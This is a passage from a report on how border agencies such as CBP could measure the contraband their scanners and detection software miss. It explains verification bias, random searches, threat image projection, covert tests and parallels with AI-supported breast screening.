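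A cheaper option is to have the analyst record a decision before seeing the software's result. The lack of an alarm could not then influence the first reading, and a box drawn in the wrong place could not distract from the rest of the image. The case for this rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence, because the experiments by Huegli's team and by Zhou showed people the software's result along with the image and did not test the alternative. This option would also save no reading time, and saving time is CBP's main reason for wanting the software. An analyst who had already decided that a truck was clean might be even quicker to dismiss a correct alarm.

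Huegli's team recommends that screeners no longer decide whether to dismiss the software's alarms. Officers would search every bag the software flags, and screeners would concentrate on finding what it missed. In the 2022 experiment, this would have raised the share of bombs flagged from 39 to 80 percent in the harder condition. Searching every flagged truck would be far too expensive, because at the same false-alarm rate of 9 percent, officers would have to search about 900 clean trucks in every 10,000. But a port could require a second scan or a dog search before an analyst dismisses the highest-scoring alarms. Those checks take minutes and do not depend on whether the analyst still trusts the software.

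## Why do seizures and hit rates not show how much was missed?

An agency choosing between second readers, slower queues and new software would like to know how much contraband it would let through under each. Agencies mostly publish how much they seized, how often a search found something, and how accurate their software is. Seizures and hit rates come only from vehicles that officers searched, so they exclude missed contraband, which was in vehicles that nobody searched.

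### A million vehicles

Suppose a million vehicles cross a border and 100 of them carry contraband. The screening system detects 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Officers search all of the roughly 20,100 flagged vehicles and find the contraband in all 80 that carry it, a hit rate of 0.4 percent. The other 20 vehicles with contraband are among the roughly 980,000 that were cleared, or about one in every 49,000 cleared vehicles.

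Now suppose that 200 vehicles carry contraband and the system detects only 40 percent of them.

| | 100 loads, 80% detected | 200 loads, 40% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged vehicles | 20,078 | 20,076 |
| Hit rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Misses | 20 | 120 |
| Cleared vehicles per miss | 49,000 | 8,200 |

The agency can fill in the top three rows from its records, and they are practically the same in both cases. To fill in the bottom two, it would have to know what was in the vehicles it cleared. If *d* is the detection rate, then

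misses = finds × (1 − *d*) / *d*

and 80 finds could go with 20 misses, 120, or (if *d* is 10 percent) 720.

An agency that tried to work out *d* from its search records would get 100 percent in both cases, because every load that officers found was in a flagged vehicle. This is verification bias, which arises when only flagged items are searched. In medicine, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a first test will seem to detect more disease than it does if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found the same bias in two studies of how well police officers recognize people who have taken drugs. The researchers had given toxicology tests only to people whom the officers judged to be under the influence.

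### Can a formula correct the records?

Officers search some vehicles whose scans looked clean, for example because the driver's story was odd. Statisticians have methods that use a few such checks to estimate the misses among the vehicles that were not searched. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the usual method with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer.

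The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Another 400 patients have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected detection rate is about 57 percent.

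The corrected rate depends on a handful of patients. If two of the 40 had cancer, it would be 77 percent. It would be 87 percent if one did and 100 percent if none did.

Border traffic would make this much worse. Suppose officers in the million-vehicle example also searched 1,000 cleared vehicles. Even in the bad case, with 120 misses and a true detection rate of 40 percent, they would find nothing about 88 percent of the time, and the formula would then give a detection rate of 100 percent. If they found one load, it would give about 8 percent.

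The method also assumes that only the scan result influenced which trucks officers searched. Officers who search a truck with a clean scan usually have a reason, so those trucks probably carry contraband more often than other cleared trucks. Extrapolating from them to all cleared trucks would overstate the number of misses.

### Referrals and seizures at CBP's portals

GAO's counts of referrals and seizures are the closest thing to a published hit rate for CBP's new scanners. There were 48 seizures from almost 28,000 cars referred (roughly one in 580) and 34 from over 15,000 trucks referred (roughly one in 440), so the hit rate was about 0.2 percent for both.

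These ratios are rough. The referrals are from fiscal 2024, which ended in September, and the seizures are from May 2024 to May 2025, so the periods share only about five months. CBP was also scanning a larger share of traffic by early 2025, and if referrals rose with it, the real hit rates were lower. GAO also counts seizures that the portals were "involved in", which could include some that were mainly due to a dog or a tip.

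Even with better-matched periods, the number of missed loads would be unknown. If the system detected 80 percent of the loads that went through the car portals, then 48 seizures mean that 60 loaded cars went through and 12 got past. If it detected 20 percent, 240 went through and 192 got past. Both calculations assume that officers found everything in the cars they searched. A hit rate of 0.2 percent is consistent with either detection rate, and with an excellent system in a lane that smugglers avoid.

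### Seventeen million scans

CBP says its large scanners made over 17 million scans in fiscal 2025, which led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics. Sabatino gave Congress these figures as evidence that the systems' effectiveness "is clear".

The number of scans measures activity. It combines sea containers, rail cars and road vehicles, which differ greatly in how CBP selects them and in what they are likely to carry. The weight of drugs measures finds, but a few large loads can dominate it. Sabatino also described a single truck at Laredo carrying nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine. About 55 such trucks would account for all 110,000 pounds, but so would 11,000 cars with ten pounds each. Without the number of seizures, nobody can calculate even a hit rate. GAO did count incidents, and found that large scanners at land crossings were involved in more than 8,400 finds of contraband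 or hidden people over five years.

According to the testimony, CBP's field operations office seizes an average of more than 1,300 pounds of drugs a day, or about 475,000 pounds a year, so large scanners contributed to less than a quarter of the total. The scanners did not necessarily miss the rest, because much of it may have been in mail, in luggage or in vehicles that no large scanner imaged. But some of it may have been in vehicles that had been scanned and had appeared clean. CBP could learn something about its misses by publishing the amount found in those vehicles separately.

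The agency's internal targets for its scanners would not show how much was missed either, because none of them is a detection rate. In 2015 it set three key performance parameters: the scanners should be available 95 percent of the time, CBP should inspect all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, and it should maintain "100 percent inspection" of targeted cargo. CBP officials told GAO that they were unsure how the agency had originally meant to measure the last two.

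### India's rising hit rate

Utpat and colleagues report that Indian Customs has achieved a higher hit rate, but they do not give the figure. They define the hit rate as the share of the models' predictions that lead officers to an irregularity. Irregularities can range from firecrackers to cosmetics packed among garments, so a rise might also reflect a change in what the models look for.

A higher hit rate helps importers, since fewer of them have their goods searched for nothing, but the number of misses could be lower, higher or unchanged. The table starts from the first case above and changes one thing at a time.

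| What changed | Finds | Flagged vehicles | Hit rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20,078 | 0.40% | 20 |
| Better software halves false alarms | 80 | 10,079 | 0.79% | 20 |
| Higher threshold halves false alarms but cuts detection to 60% | 60 | 10,059 | 0.60% | 40 |
| Twice as many vehicles carry contraband | 160 | 20,156 | 0.79% | 40 |

The hit rate rises in all three changed cases, and the misses double in two of them. Publishing the number of finds and flags alongside the hit rate would help tell the cases apart, but only if the amount of smuggling had stayed the same.

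### China's accuracy figures

China's customs service reports the accuracy of its algorithms and plans to use the better-developed ones nationwide, such as those above 95 percent. According to the World Customs Organization's case study, letting regional offices adjust their algorithms has raised overall accuracy for large scanners by about 5 percent and cut the false-alarm rate by 8 percent. It is not clear whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points.

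If accuracy means the share of all images classified correctly, it hardly depends on misses, because nearly all images are clean. In the million-vehicle example, it is 98.0 percent whether there are 20 misses or 120. The 5 percent rise could then have come entirely from fewer false alarms, and an algorithm could meet the 95 percent threshold just by flagging less than 5 percent of images.

The 95 percent accuracy threshold would be much more informative if half of the service's test images contained the goods in question. An algorithm with 2 percent false alarms would then have to detect 92 percent of the goods to reach it. The case study does not describe the test images, and its section on image analysis gives no miss rate.

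The service considers its software as accurate as an officer with two or three years' experience. But as the example shows, two readers can be equally accurate while one detects twice as much contraband as the other. Even if the software and the officers miss the same amount, nobody outside the service knows how much that is.

### When seizures rise or fall

China's customs service also credits the software with "significantly increasing seizures". It may be right, but a rise in seizures can have several causes. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, warns that seizures depend on the size of the illegal flow, on interdiction efforts and on efforts to counter smuggling.

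With 200 loads and 40 percent detection, screening finds 80 loads and misses 120. If detection improves to 80 percent, finds double to 160 and misses fall to 40. If the number of loads doubles instead, finds also double to 160, but misses rise to 240.

In October 2026, Ray Provencio, director of CBP's El Paso field office, presented rising seizures as a sign of success. He said officers were seizing "two to three times more narcotics in some categories" than the year before and credited scanners, low-energy portals, dogs and the officers' skills, according to Texas Border Business' *CBP Highlights End-of-Year Border Security Successes in El Paso*. CBP's air branch there reported a rise of more than 700 percent in drug seizures, but Infobae's *Aumentan hasta 700% decomisos de droga en la frontera de Chihuhua* (2026) notes that the branch did not give the quantity of drugs.

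The weight of fentanyl seized at Arizona's ports fell by 30 percent. Roque Caza, head of the Tucson field office, said CBP was "making it harder" for the cartels to get drugs into the country, according to *CBP touts lower migrant crossings; fentanyl seizures drop*.

Both officials could be right about their own ports. But if a rise and a fall in seizures both count as success, seizures can't be used to test whether screening works. The Arizona trend also depends on whether seizures are counted or weighed. The total weight fell while the number of seizures rose by about 10 percent, so the average seizure was about 36 percent smaller. KJZZ's *CBP says officers carried out more fentanyl seizures of smaller quantities* (2026) led with the rising count.

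The fall in weight has several other explanations. Experts cited in the Arizona coverage mention lower demand, trouble getting the raw chemicals, and conflict within the Sinaloa Cartel. Caza himself said the loads were smaller and better hidden, which would make some of them harder to detect. Seizures also depend on officers' effort. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's investigations branch spent about 30 percent fewer hours on fentanyl in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and that the branch's fentanyl seizures fell by 39 percent.

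There is a similar dispute over cocaine in Rotterdam. Seizures there fell from 45.5 tonnes in 2023 to nearly 26 in 2024, and Dutch authorities said this was because tighter security and international cooperation had reduced smuggling, according to The Brussels Times' *Cocaine seizures fall sharply in the Port of Rotterdam*. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organization, thinks criminals have adapted instead. Seizures fell by more than 60 percent in Antwerp and by over half in Germany in the same year. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) adds that Dutch Customs made more interceptions in Rotterdam as the tonnage fell, because the loads were smaller.

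Evidence from outside the ports favors GI-TOC, at least for Europe as a whole. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Cocaine* (June 2026) reported that the drug's availability was still increasing, so smuggling into Europe is unlikely to have collapsed. But this doesn't show what happened in Rotterdam. The port may have been missing more small loads, or smugglers may have gone elsewhere because its screening had improved.

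### Training on what officers found

The missing information misleads people, and it can also bias the software if developers retrain it on the results of the searches it recommended.

Suppose there are 100 smuggled loads, half packed in a familiar way and half in an unfamiliar one. The software detects 90 percent of the familiar loads and 10 percent of the unfamiliar ones, so officers find 45 familiar loads and 5 unfamiliar ones. Developers then retrain the software on those 50 finds, which are mostly familiar loads, and the new version detects 94 percent of the familiar loads and 6 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Officers still make 50 finds, so the total doesn't show that the software has become worse at detecting unfamiliar loads. If smugglers then pack 80 of the 100 loads in the unfamiliar way, finds drop to about 24, which the agency could easily mistake for a fall in smuggling.

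Developers may also train the software on cleared vehicles as examples of clean ones. If some of those vehicles carried missed loads, the software learns to treat such loads as ordinary. With 20 or even 120 misses among 980,000 cleared vehicles, this effect is probably small compared with that of having too few unfamiliar loads among the finds.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, measured the problem using real import declarations from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything. The researchers therefore knew which declarations were fraudulent, including those their software would not have picked. They simulated several years in which customs gradually cut inspections to 10 percent of goods. Each week the software selected what to inspect, received only the results of those inspections, and was retrained.

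Researchers scored two versions of the software by the extra duty each brought in, as a share of what a perfect choice of inspections would have raised. One version always chose the most suspicious goods, while the other chose a tenth of its inspections at random.

| Country | Most suspicious only | One-tenth random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 62% |
| N | 83% | 84% |
| T | 16% | 57% |

In Country T, software that selected only the most suspicious goods for inspection did badly even as its training data grew. Trade there was changing; for one group of products, a new country became the dominant source after 2017. The researchers concluded that the software kept selecting inspections that provided little information about the new patterns. In the other two countries, selecting only the most suspicious goods made little difference.

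So feedback can ruin a system, but it doesn't always. The study is about declarations, and image software might do better, because an X-ray of a steel drum looks much the same whichever country the drum comes from, or worse, because ways of packing contraband change. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper on insurance claims, supports the general worry about feedback. It proves that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can prevent a model from converging on the right answer, however many claims investigators check.

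Training on finds that did not depend on the software reduces the danger. India's officers can supply some, because they read every scan.

### What the figures are good for

Seizures give a minimum figure for smuggling. In the year to May 2025, for example, at least 48 loaded cars must have gone through CBP's portals. Underwood (2023), in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime*, observes that most analysis of global illicit trade starts from seizures because little else about it is visible. Hit rates measure the burden on everyone else, which a port needs to know to plan staff and parking space.

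Finds can also show which of two programs is better. Suppose a port runs both on the same scans, and officers search every vehicle that either one flags. They find 80 loads that program B had flagged and 60 that program A had flagged, with some overlap. Nobody knows the total number of loads, *N*, but it cancels out:

(80 / *N*) ÷ (60 / *N*) = 1.33

Suppose program B's detection rate is a third higher than program A's. The rates could be 80 and 60 percent, or 8 and 6 percent, so a port could use the comparison to choose a program without knowing how much that program misses. CBP awarded three contracts for developing algorithms and could compare the results this way.

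An agency can learn the most about misses from its finds when it records which check made each one. *Comparing Decision Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) describes the search for people hidden in trucks at the French port of Calais in 2007 and 2008. French officers screened every truck. British officers then searched about a third of the trucks in sheds, and mobile teams checked more at the dockside. French officers found only about half of all the people discovered, while the officers in the sheds found 30 percent and the mobile teams 20 percent.

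If everyone found later was already in a truck when the French screened it, the French check detected at most half of the people who went through it. The true rate was probably lower, because the British did not search most of the trucks in the sheds, and some people presumably reached England undetected.

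## How can an agency find out what it cleared by mistake?

To learn about its misses, an agency has to check some vehicles it had no reason to suspect. It can search cleared vehicles at random or have a second analyst reread their scans. It can also run tests with known answers by inserting images of threats into scans or hiding real objects in test vehicles. When police find a smuggled load inland, the agency can review the scan taken when the vehicle crossed.

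### Random searches of cleared cars

GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes CBP's program of random searches, the Compliance Examination program (COMPEX). A computer picks cars at random from those that officers have cleared for entry. Officers take these cars to secondary inspection and run a standard set of checks. Any violation they find is one the normal inspection missed.

CBP calculates two figures from the results. The compliance rate is the share of cars whose occupants are obeying all federal, state and local laws. It was above 99 percent in every year from fiscal 2015 through 2018, close to the target of 99.5 percent. The interception rate is the share of major violations, such as drug offenses and banned weapons, that officers catch in normal inspections:

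interception rate = caught / (caught + *r* × cleared)

Here *r* is the share of random searches that find a major violation, and "cleared" is all the traffic that officers did not send to secondary inspection. The result is very close to a detection rate, which an agency cannot calculate from seizures and hit rates.

GAO's public report omits the interception rate because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered it sensitive. But it discloses that CBP's target was lower than the rate CBP was already achieving, so CBP could have met the target even if its performance had declined. CBP agreed to set a more ambitious target for fiscal 2020. According to GAO, CBP expected in August 2025 to have one by the beginning of 2028.

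Chance strongly affects the formula's result. In the earlier example of a million vehicles, officers found 80 loads and missed either 20 or 120 others among the 980,000 cleared vehicles. Suppose the agency searches 50,000 of the cleared vehicles at random. If there were 20 misses, it should find about one load, which gives an estimated interception rate of 80 percent. But it could easily find none, which gives 100 percent, or two, which gives 67 percent. If there were 120 misses, it should find about six, which gives 40 percent.

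The estimate also depends on officers searching the right cars thoroughly. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing the sample, or search as thoroughly as the program required. If an officer waves through a selected family and searches the next car instead, the sample becomes less random. DHS acknowledges in its *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) that its estimates assume the searches find every violation. If searches find only half, the true number of misses is twice the estimate.

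COMPEX also measures the whole inspection, so a car that was never scanned counts the same as one whose scan looked clean. CBP would have to report results for scanned cars separately to learn how well its scanners and software perform.

### No random searches at land ports since 2020

CBP suspended COMPEX at land ports on March 21, 2020, when the pandemic cut travel. The program was still suspended in February 2024, while the field operations office reviewed its methods. Officials later said it would not run in fiscal 2026 and that they did not know when it would resume, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

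CBP began putting scanners ahead of the booths in 2020, the year the random searches stopped. Those searches could have shown whether the new scanners reduced misses, so CBP has apparently lacked that check for nearly the whole time it has been installing them.

COMPEX has never covered trucks. CBP considered adding them but decided that this would hold up trade. Officials told GAO that violations are rarer in trucks, so the sample would have to be larger, and that each search takes longer. Both points are true, but truck portals also contribute to seizures of far more drugs by weight than car portals do. The US Code (2019) requires DHS to estimate how many infractions by major violators go uncaught, for cargo as well as travelers, but the department's published estimate covers only travelers.

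DHS says the COMPEX sample is too small to estimate how many inadmissible people get through the ports, and that CBP cannot search more vehicles while keeping trade and travel moving. GAO had written in 2019 that the program's national estimates had practically no sampling error. Both statements can be right, because a sample large enough to measure common violations can be much too small to measure rare ones.

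International rules allow random checks. The Union Customs Code, which the EU adopted in 2013, requires customs controls other than random checks to be based mainly on risk analysis. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement lets customs services select some consignments at random. Neither provision sets a minimum number of random checks or requires a service to use the results to estimate its missed detections.

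### How many searches are enough?

Suppose an agency searches *n* cleared vehicles at random and finds nothing. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a share *p* of cleared vehicles carry contraband, the chance of finding none in *n* random searches of those vehicles falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agency that finds nothing in 3,000 such searches can therefore be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one load per 1,000 cleared vehicles.

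With 20 misses among 980,000 cleared vehicles, the miss rate is one in 49,000. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the agency would need to search 3 × 49,000, or 147,000, cleared vehicles and find nothing. It would probably fail even if the rate were exactly one in 49,000, because that many searches would then turn up three loads on average.

An agency needs fewer searches to tell good screening from bad. In 60,000 random searches, it should find one or two missed loads if screening had missed 20, and about seven if screening had missed 120. If the agency treated four or more finds as a sign of the worse case, it would be wrong less than 7 percent of the time, whichever case was true.

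The number of searches needed barely depends on traffic volume. At a crossing that clears 980,000 vehicles a year, 147,000 searches would mean stopping 15 percent of them. Across the 76 million cars that cross the southwest border each year, the same number would mean stopping about one in 520. A national estimate is therefore much more practical than a separate one for each port.

### Searching more where misses are likely

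An agency can learn more from the same number of searches by searching a larger share of the vehicles that the software scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

In the following example, 100 of 120 missed loads are among the 50,000 vehicles with scores just below the threshold. The agency does not know this. It has enough officers for 10,000 searches and splits the searches evenly between two groups.

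| Score | Cleared vehicles | Missed loads | Searches | Expected finds | Vehicles each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower | 930,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 186 |

A typical result would be ten finds in the first group and none in the second. Each find represents ten vehicles, so the estimate is 100 misses. The margin of error runs from about 50 to 180, which rules out a total as low as 20. If the agency had spread its 10,000 searches evenly over all cleared vehicles, it would have found about one load on average, and none 29 percent of the time.

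The second group is harder to check. If 5,000 searches find nothing, the miss rate there is probably below 3 in 5,000, which could still mean up to 558 missed loads among 930,000 vehicles. Sampling near the threshold can therefore reveal poor screening with relatively few searches, but it can't prove that the screening works well.

Searches need to include some vehicles with low scores, even though nearly all of those searches will find nothing. If the software does not recognize some way of packing contraband, loads packed that way will get low scores, and weighting the results cannot make up for vehicles that had no chance of being searched. Vehicles that were never scanned have no score and need a separate group.

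In breast screening, software does not always give missed cases a high score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 305 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, after a scan that had seemed normal. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Only 40 percent of these cancers had a score of 10, and 7.5 percent had a score of 1. A check limited to scans with a score of 10 would have overlooked most of these cancers.

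### Rereading cleared images

In a blind rereading, the agency gives a random sample of cleared images to a second analyst, who can't see the software's score or the first analyst's decision. The agency should mix in scans known to contain contraband to measure how much the second analyst misses.

Rereading is meant to catch cases the software missed, and hiding the software's result matters because seeing it can make readers miss them too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary work.

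Breast screening has also tried independent rereading, with software as the extra reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Dembrower and colleagues found three readings worked better than two. A customs service could similarly run software in the background on images its analysts have cleared.

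Screening can still miss cases when a second person reads every image. Germany's breast-screening program detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two people read every examination.

The larger problem at a border is confirming a suspicion. One analyst could reread 147,000 cleared images in about 2,450 hours at one minute each, which is less than a year and a half of work. But if the analyst wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean images, the agency would have about 2,900 suspicious images, of which two or three might show real contraband, and it couldn't tell which because the trucks would be gone.

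The agency could instead reread images while the vehicles are still at the port. This is easiest for containers, which often wait there. Suppose a second analyst rereads 50,000 randomly chosen images and officers search the roughly 1,000 vehicles that the analyst flags. If there are 120 misses among 980,000 cleared vehicles, the sample would contain about six of them. If the second analyst notices between 35 and 80 percent of what the first reading missed, as in the earlier example, officers would find two to five missed loads while searching a fiftieth as many vehicles.

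Two readers can also provide an estimate of what both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that each reads every image and finds 80 loads, and that 64 of these are the same. The second reader found 80 percent of the first reader's loads, so 80 is probably about 80 percent of the total:

80 × 80 / 64 = 100

This works only if the two readers' errors are independent. If both struggle with the same dense loads, their finds will overlap more than the formula assumes. In the earlier example, where 13 percent of contraband escaped both, they would both have found the same 73 loads, and the formula would give a total of 88 instead of 100. The agency would believe the first reader had missed 8 loads when the true number was 20.

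### Inserting threats into scans

With threat image projection, the agency adds an image of a threat to a scan, so it knows what the screener should find. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports test their screeners this way.

The technique also works for cargo. When two objects overlap in a transmission scan, the share of the beam that passes through both is the product of the shares that each would let through alone. If the cargo lets 40 percent through at some point and a hidden object would let 50 percent through, 20 percent passes through both. A program can therefore take an object from one scan and place it in another by multiplying the two images. *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* found no significant difference between images made this way and scans of real threats. The technique can also move, rotate or enlarge the object so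 that analysts do not keep seeing the same image.

Inserting fake threats into scan images measures the detection rate quickly and precisely. If a command center reads 10,000 images a day and inserts a threat into one in 500, it will have 400 results after 20 days. If analysts find 320 of the 400 threats, the detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. No truck has to wait for a search, provided the system tells the analyst about the insertion before anyone at the booth acts on the fake threat.

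When software reads the images first, the agency has to insert test threats before the software reads the scan. If it inserts them only into images that have already reached an analyst, it will measure the analyst's performance but learn nothing about the images that the software did not send to an analyst.

An agency that estimates its misses from the detection rate for inserted threats may get too low a number. If officers find 80 loads and analysts detect 80 percent of inserted threats, the formula from the previous section gives 20 misses. But smugglers try to avoid notice, while the inserted objects come from a library of things the agency already knows about, so analysts may detect a smaller share of real loads. If they detect only 40 percent, there are 120 misses. The insertions also make threats appear more often than real contraband does, which probably makes analysts more alert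 than usual.

Threat image projection is best for tracking change. If the detection rate falls from 80 to 65 percent after the agency installs new software, while the image library and analysts stay the same, the agency has good reason to suspect the software or how people use it.

### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to get a real or simulated object past officers who do not know about the test. This can reveal a failure at any stage, such as when nobody scans the vehicle or a searcher overlooks the object.

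CBP has a division that tests for such mistakes. It ran 213 tests at land ports from fiscal 2013 through 2018, according to GAO. Many involved false documents or impostors. Only 48 tested whether scanning equipment would lead officers to contraband, and another 34 tested whether dogs would. GAO's public report omits all the results because DHS considered them sensitive.

GAO criticized how CBP used the results. The division wrote a summary of each test or group of tests at a port, recording what officers did and whether they caught the tester. But it left 135 of the 213 tests out of any wider analysis, so a weakness common to several ports could have gone unnoticed. Officials replied that there were too few tests of some kinds to analyze together. In January 2022, CBP gave GAO a new policy that calls for a yearly report analyzing the results.

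The officials had a point about the numbers. If officers miss 2 test objects out of 20, the observed miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. Even if all 48 scanner tests had succeeded, the true miss rate could have been as high as 6 percent. To measure a detection rate of around 80 percent to within five percentage points, CBP would need about 250 tests, which would take about three decades at the pace of those six years.

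Even a small number of tests can help show why something was missed. If a test object gets through because the image never reached an analyst, CBP can fix that without knowing how often it happens. But the testers decide what to hide and where, so the success rate depends partly on how hard they make the tests. A port's results could improve just because its tests got easier.

### Working back from a later find

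A later arrest or seizure can reveal a missed load. When police or another part of CBP makes one, CBP field offices may check whether the person recently came through a land port. Staff then review the inspection record and video to try to determine whether the contraband was in the vehicle at the time. They may use what they learn to warn officers about new ways of hiding contraband and about weaknesses in inspections.

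GAO's account of these reviews does not mention the scan. A review can include the scan only if the agency kept the image, the software's version and score, and the analyst's decision, and linked them all to the vehicle. Lithuania's DIRVA system keeps records of this kind, but many of CBP's older image viewers cannot do so.

The archived image can show what went wrong, but reviewers who know where the drugs were will tend to see them. A fairer test is to mix the image with clean ones and give the set to several analysts who do not know about the seizure. If most flag the image, the first analyst probably made a mistake. If none do, more training is unlikely to help, and the port may need a different kind of scanner or a dog.

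Some of these cases will not be misses. For example, someone may have loaded the drugs after the truck crossed the border. Doctors have the same difficulty with cancers that appear between screening rounds. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that such a cancer may have grown since the scan, been invisible on it, or been visible but overlooked.

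If contraband shows up in a scan at a second port, and the first port's archived image shows the same shape in the same place, the contraband was already there at the first scan. The second port can also find things by chance or by searching for its own reasons, as British officers did at Calais after the French had checked the same trucks.

Tracing smuggled loads back to the border can't show how many an agency missed, because nobody knows what share of missed loads is ever found. If police find one, the agency could have missed two or two hundred. The loads police find are also likely to have been carried by people who were careless or already under suspicion.

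DHS has tried to estimate the total for cocaine by starting from the amount shipped. Its metrics report compares the 26 tonnes that officers seized at ports of entry in fiscal 2022 with an intelligence estimate of 1,187 tonnes headed for the country, a seizure rate of 2.2 percent. The estimate does not separate cocaine that went through land ports from cocaine that took other routes, so most of the other 98 percent may never have come near a scanner.

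### Why breast screening can count its misses

Breast screening has the same problem as border screening, since doctors do not operate on women whose scans look normal. But many of the cancers they miss soon cause symptoms. Doctors call these interval cancers and can count many of their misses this way, without random searches.

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, used cancers diagnosed between screenings to test software that decides how many radiologists read a scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans and one read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

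The final results came out in January 2026, after researchers had followed the women for two years. The table combines figures from Lund University and from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The first row is calculated from their other results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | about 338 | about 262 |
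| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance, although the university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does show that the AI method was unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 18 percent, which was within the 20 percent limit the researchers set in advance. The rise in the detection rate is stronger evidence in the software's favor.

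Some misses in the trial also seem never to have come to light. Because the groups were random, they should have contained about the same number of cancers, but screening and follow-up together found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some cancers in the second group had probably gone unnoticed even after two years, which would put its true detection rate below 73.8 percent. Some of these may never cause any harm, though the trial did not measure that. At a border, nearly all the misses may stay hidden.

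For customs services, the MASAI results are encouraging about using software to help divide up the work, but they do not support leaving images unread, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

Interval cancers are also useful for testing new software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a program. The share of cancers found by screening that received the top score rose from 87 to almost 94 percent, but among interval cancers it stayed at about 45 percent. The new version was better only at spotting cancers that people had already found. A customs service that tested an upgrade only on past seizures would not learn whether the software had improved at finding what its officers missed. It should keep the scans of known misses as a separate test.

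A border agency could run a trial like MASAI by randomly assigning trucks to machine-first reading or to an analyst who reads everything, then comparing how many missed loads from each group police find later. If police were equally likely to find a missed load from either group, the comparison would show which method missed more, even though the totals stayed unknown. But contraband in the million-vehicle example is about 70 times rarer than cancer was in MASAI, so the agency would need about 7 million vehicles to have as many cases. If it missed 20 percent of those loads and police later found one in 20 of the missed ones, there would be only about seven finds across both groups, so the agency would have to add random searches to learn much.

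### What would a yearly check cost?

DHS does not estimate how much delay extra searches would cause, so a rough estimate of what a modest program would involve is useful.

Suppose CBP made 10,000 random searches a year, weighted toward vehicles just below the threshold, and had analysts reread 50,000 cleared images and send 1,000 vehicles for search. If each search takes one officer up to two hours and each image takes a minute, the total is at most about 23,000 hours, or the work of 13 people. The 11,000 searches would add about a quarter to the roughly 43,000 referrals from portals in fiscal 2024. This seems manageable for a field operations office with nearly 34,000 staff, although the burden would be heavier at short-staffed ports.

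Drivers and traders would bear the rest of the burden, up to 22,000 hours of delay, though nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. Two hours in the sun would do more damage to a load of fresh vegetables than to a load of machine parts. CBP could reduce the harm by making fewer random searches at busy times, as long as it still made some and weighted the results to account for the lower search rate. If it made none, it would not learn how much analysts miss when they are most rushed.

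CBP could also shorten the delay by using lighter checks, such as a dog and a second scan, and unloading only some of the vehicles. The resulting estimate of mistaken clearances would be a minimum, because anything the lighter checks missed would count as clean. Fully unloading a random subset would show how much the lighter checks miss.

Storing the images would probably cost much less. If each scan takes up 20 megabytes (an assumption, since file sizes vary), 17 million scans a year come to 340 terabytes. Storing that much data costs little compared with the millions of dollars that CBP expects to pay to install a single truck portal. Deciding how long to keep the images is harder, because an image deleted after 30 days is no help if police find the load, or a driver confesses, six months later.

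## Which outside bodies check these systems, and what must agencies show?

By the rough estimate above, CBP could check a sample of its cleared vehicles each year with the work of about 13 people. The result might embarrass the agency, though, and nobody at a port would notice if it never did the check. Outside bodies such as auditors, Congress and the White House budget office could insist on the check, but so far they have pressed CBP mostly on buying, installing and repairing its scanners.

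### What GAO asked CBP to measure

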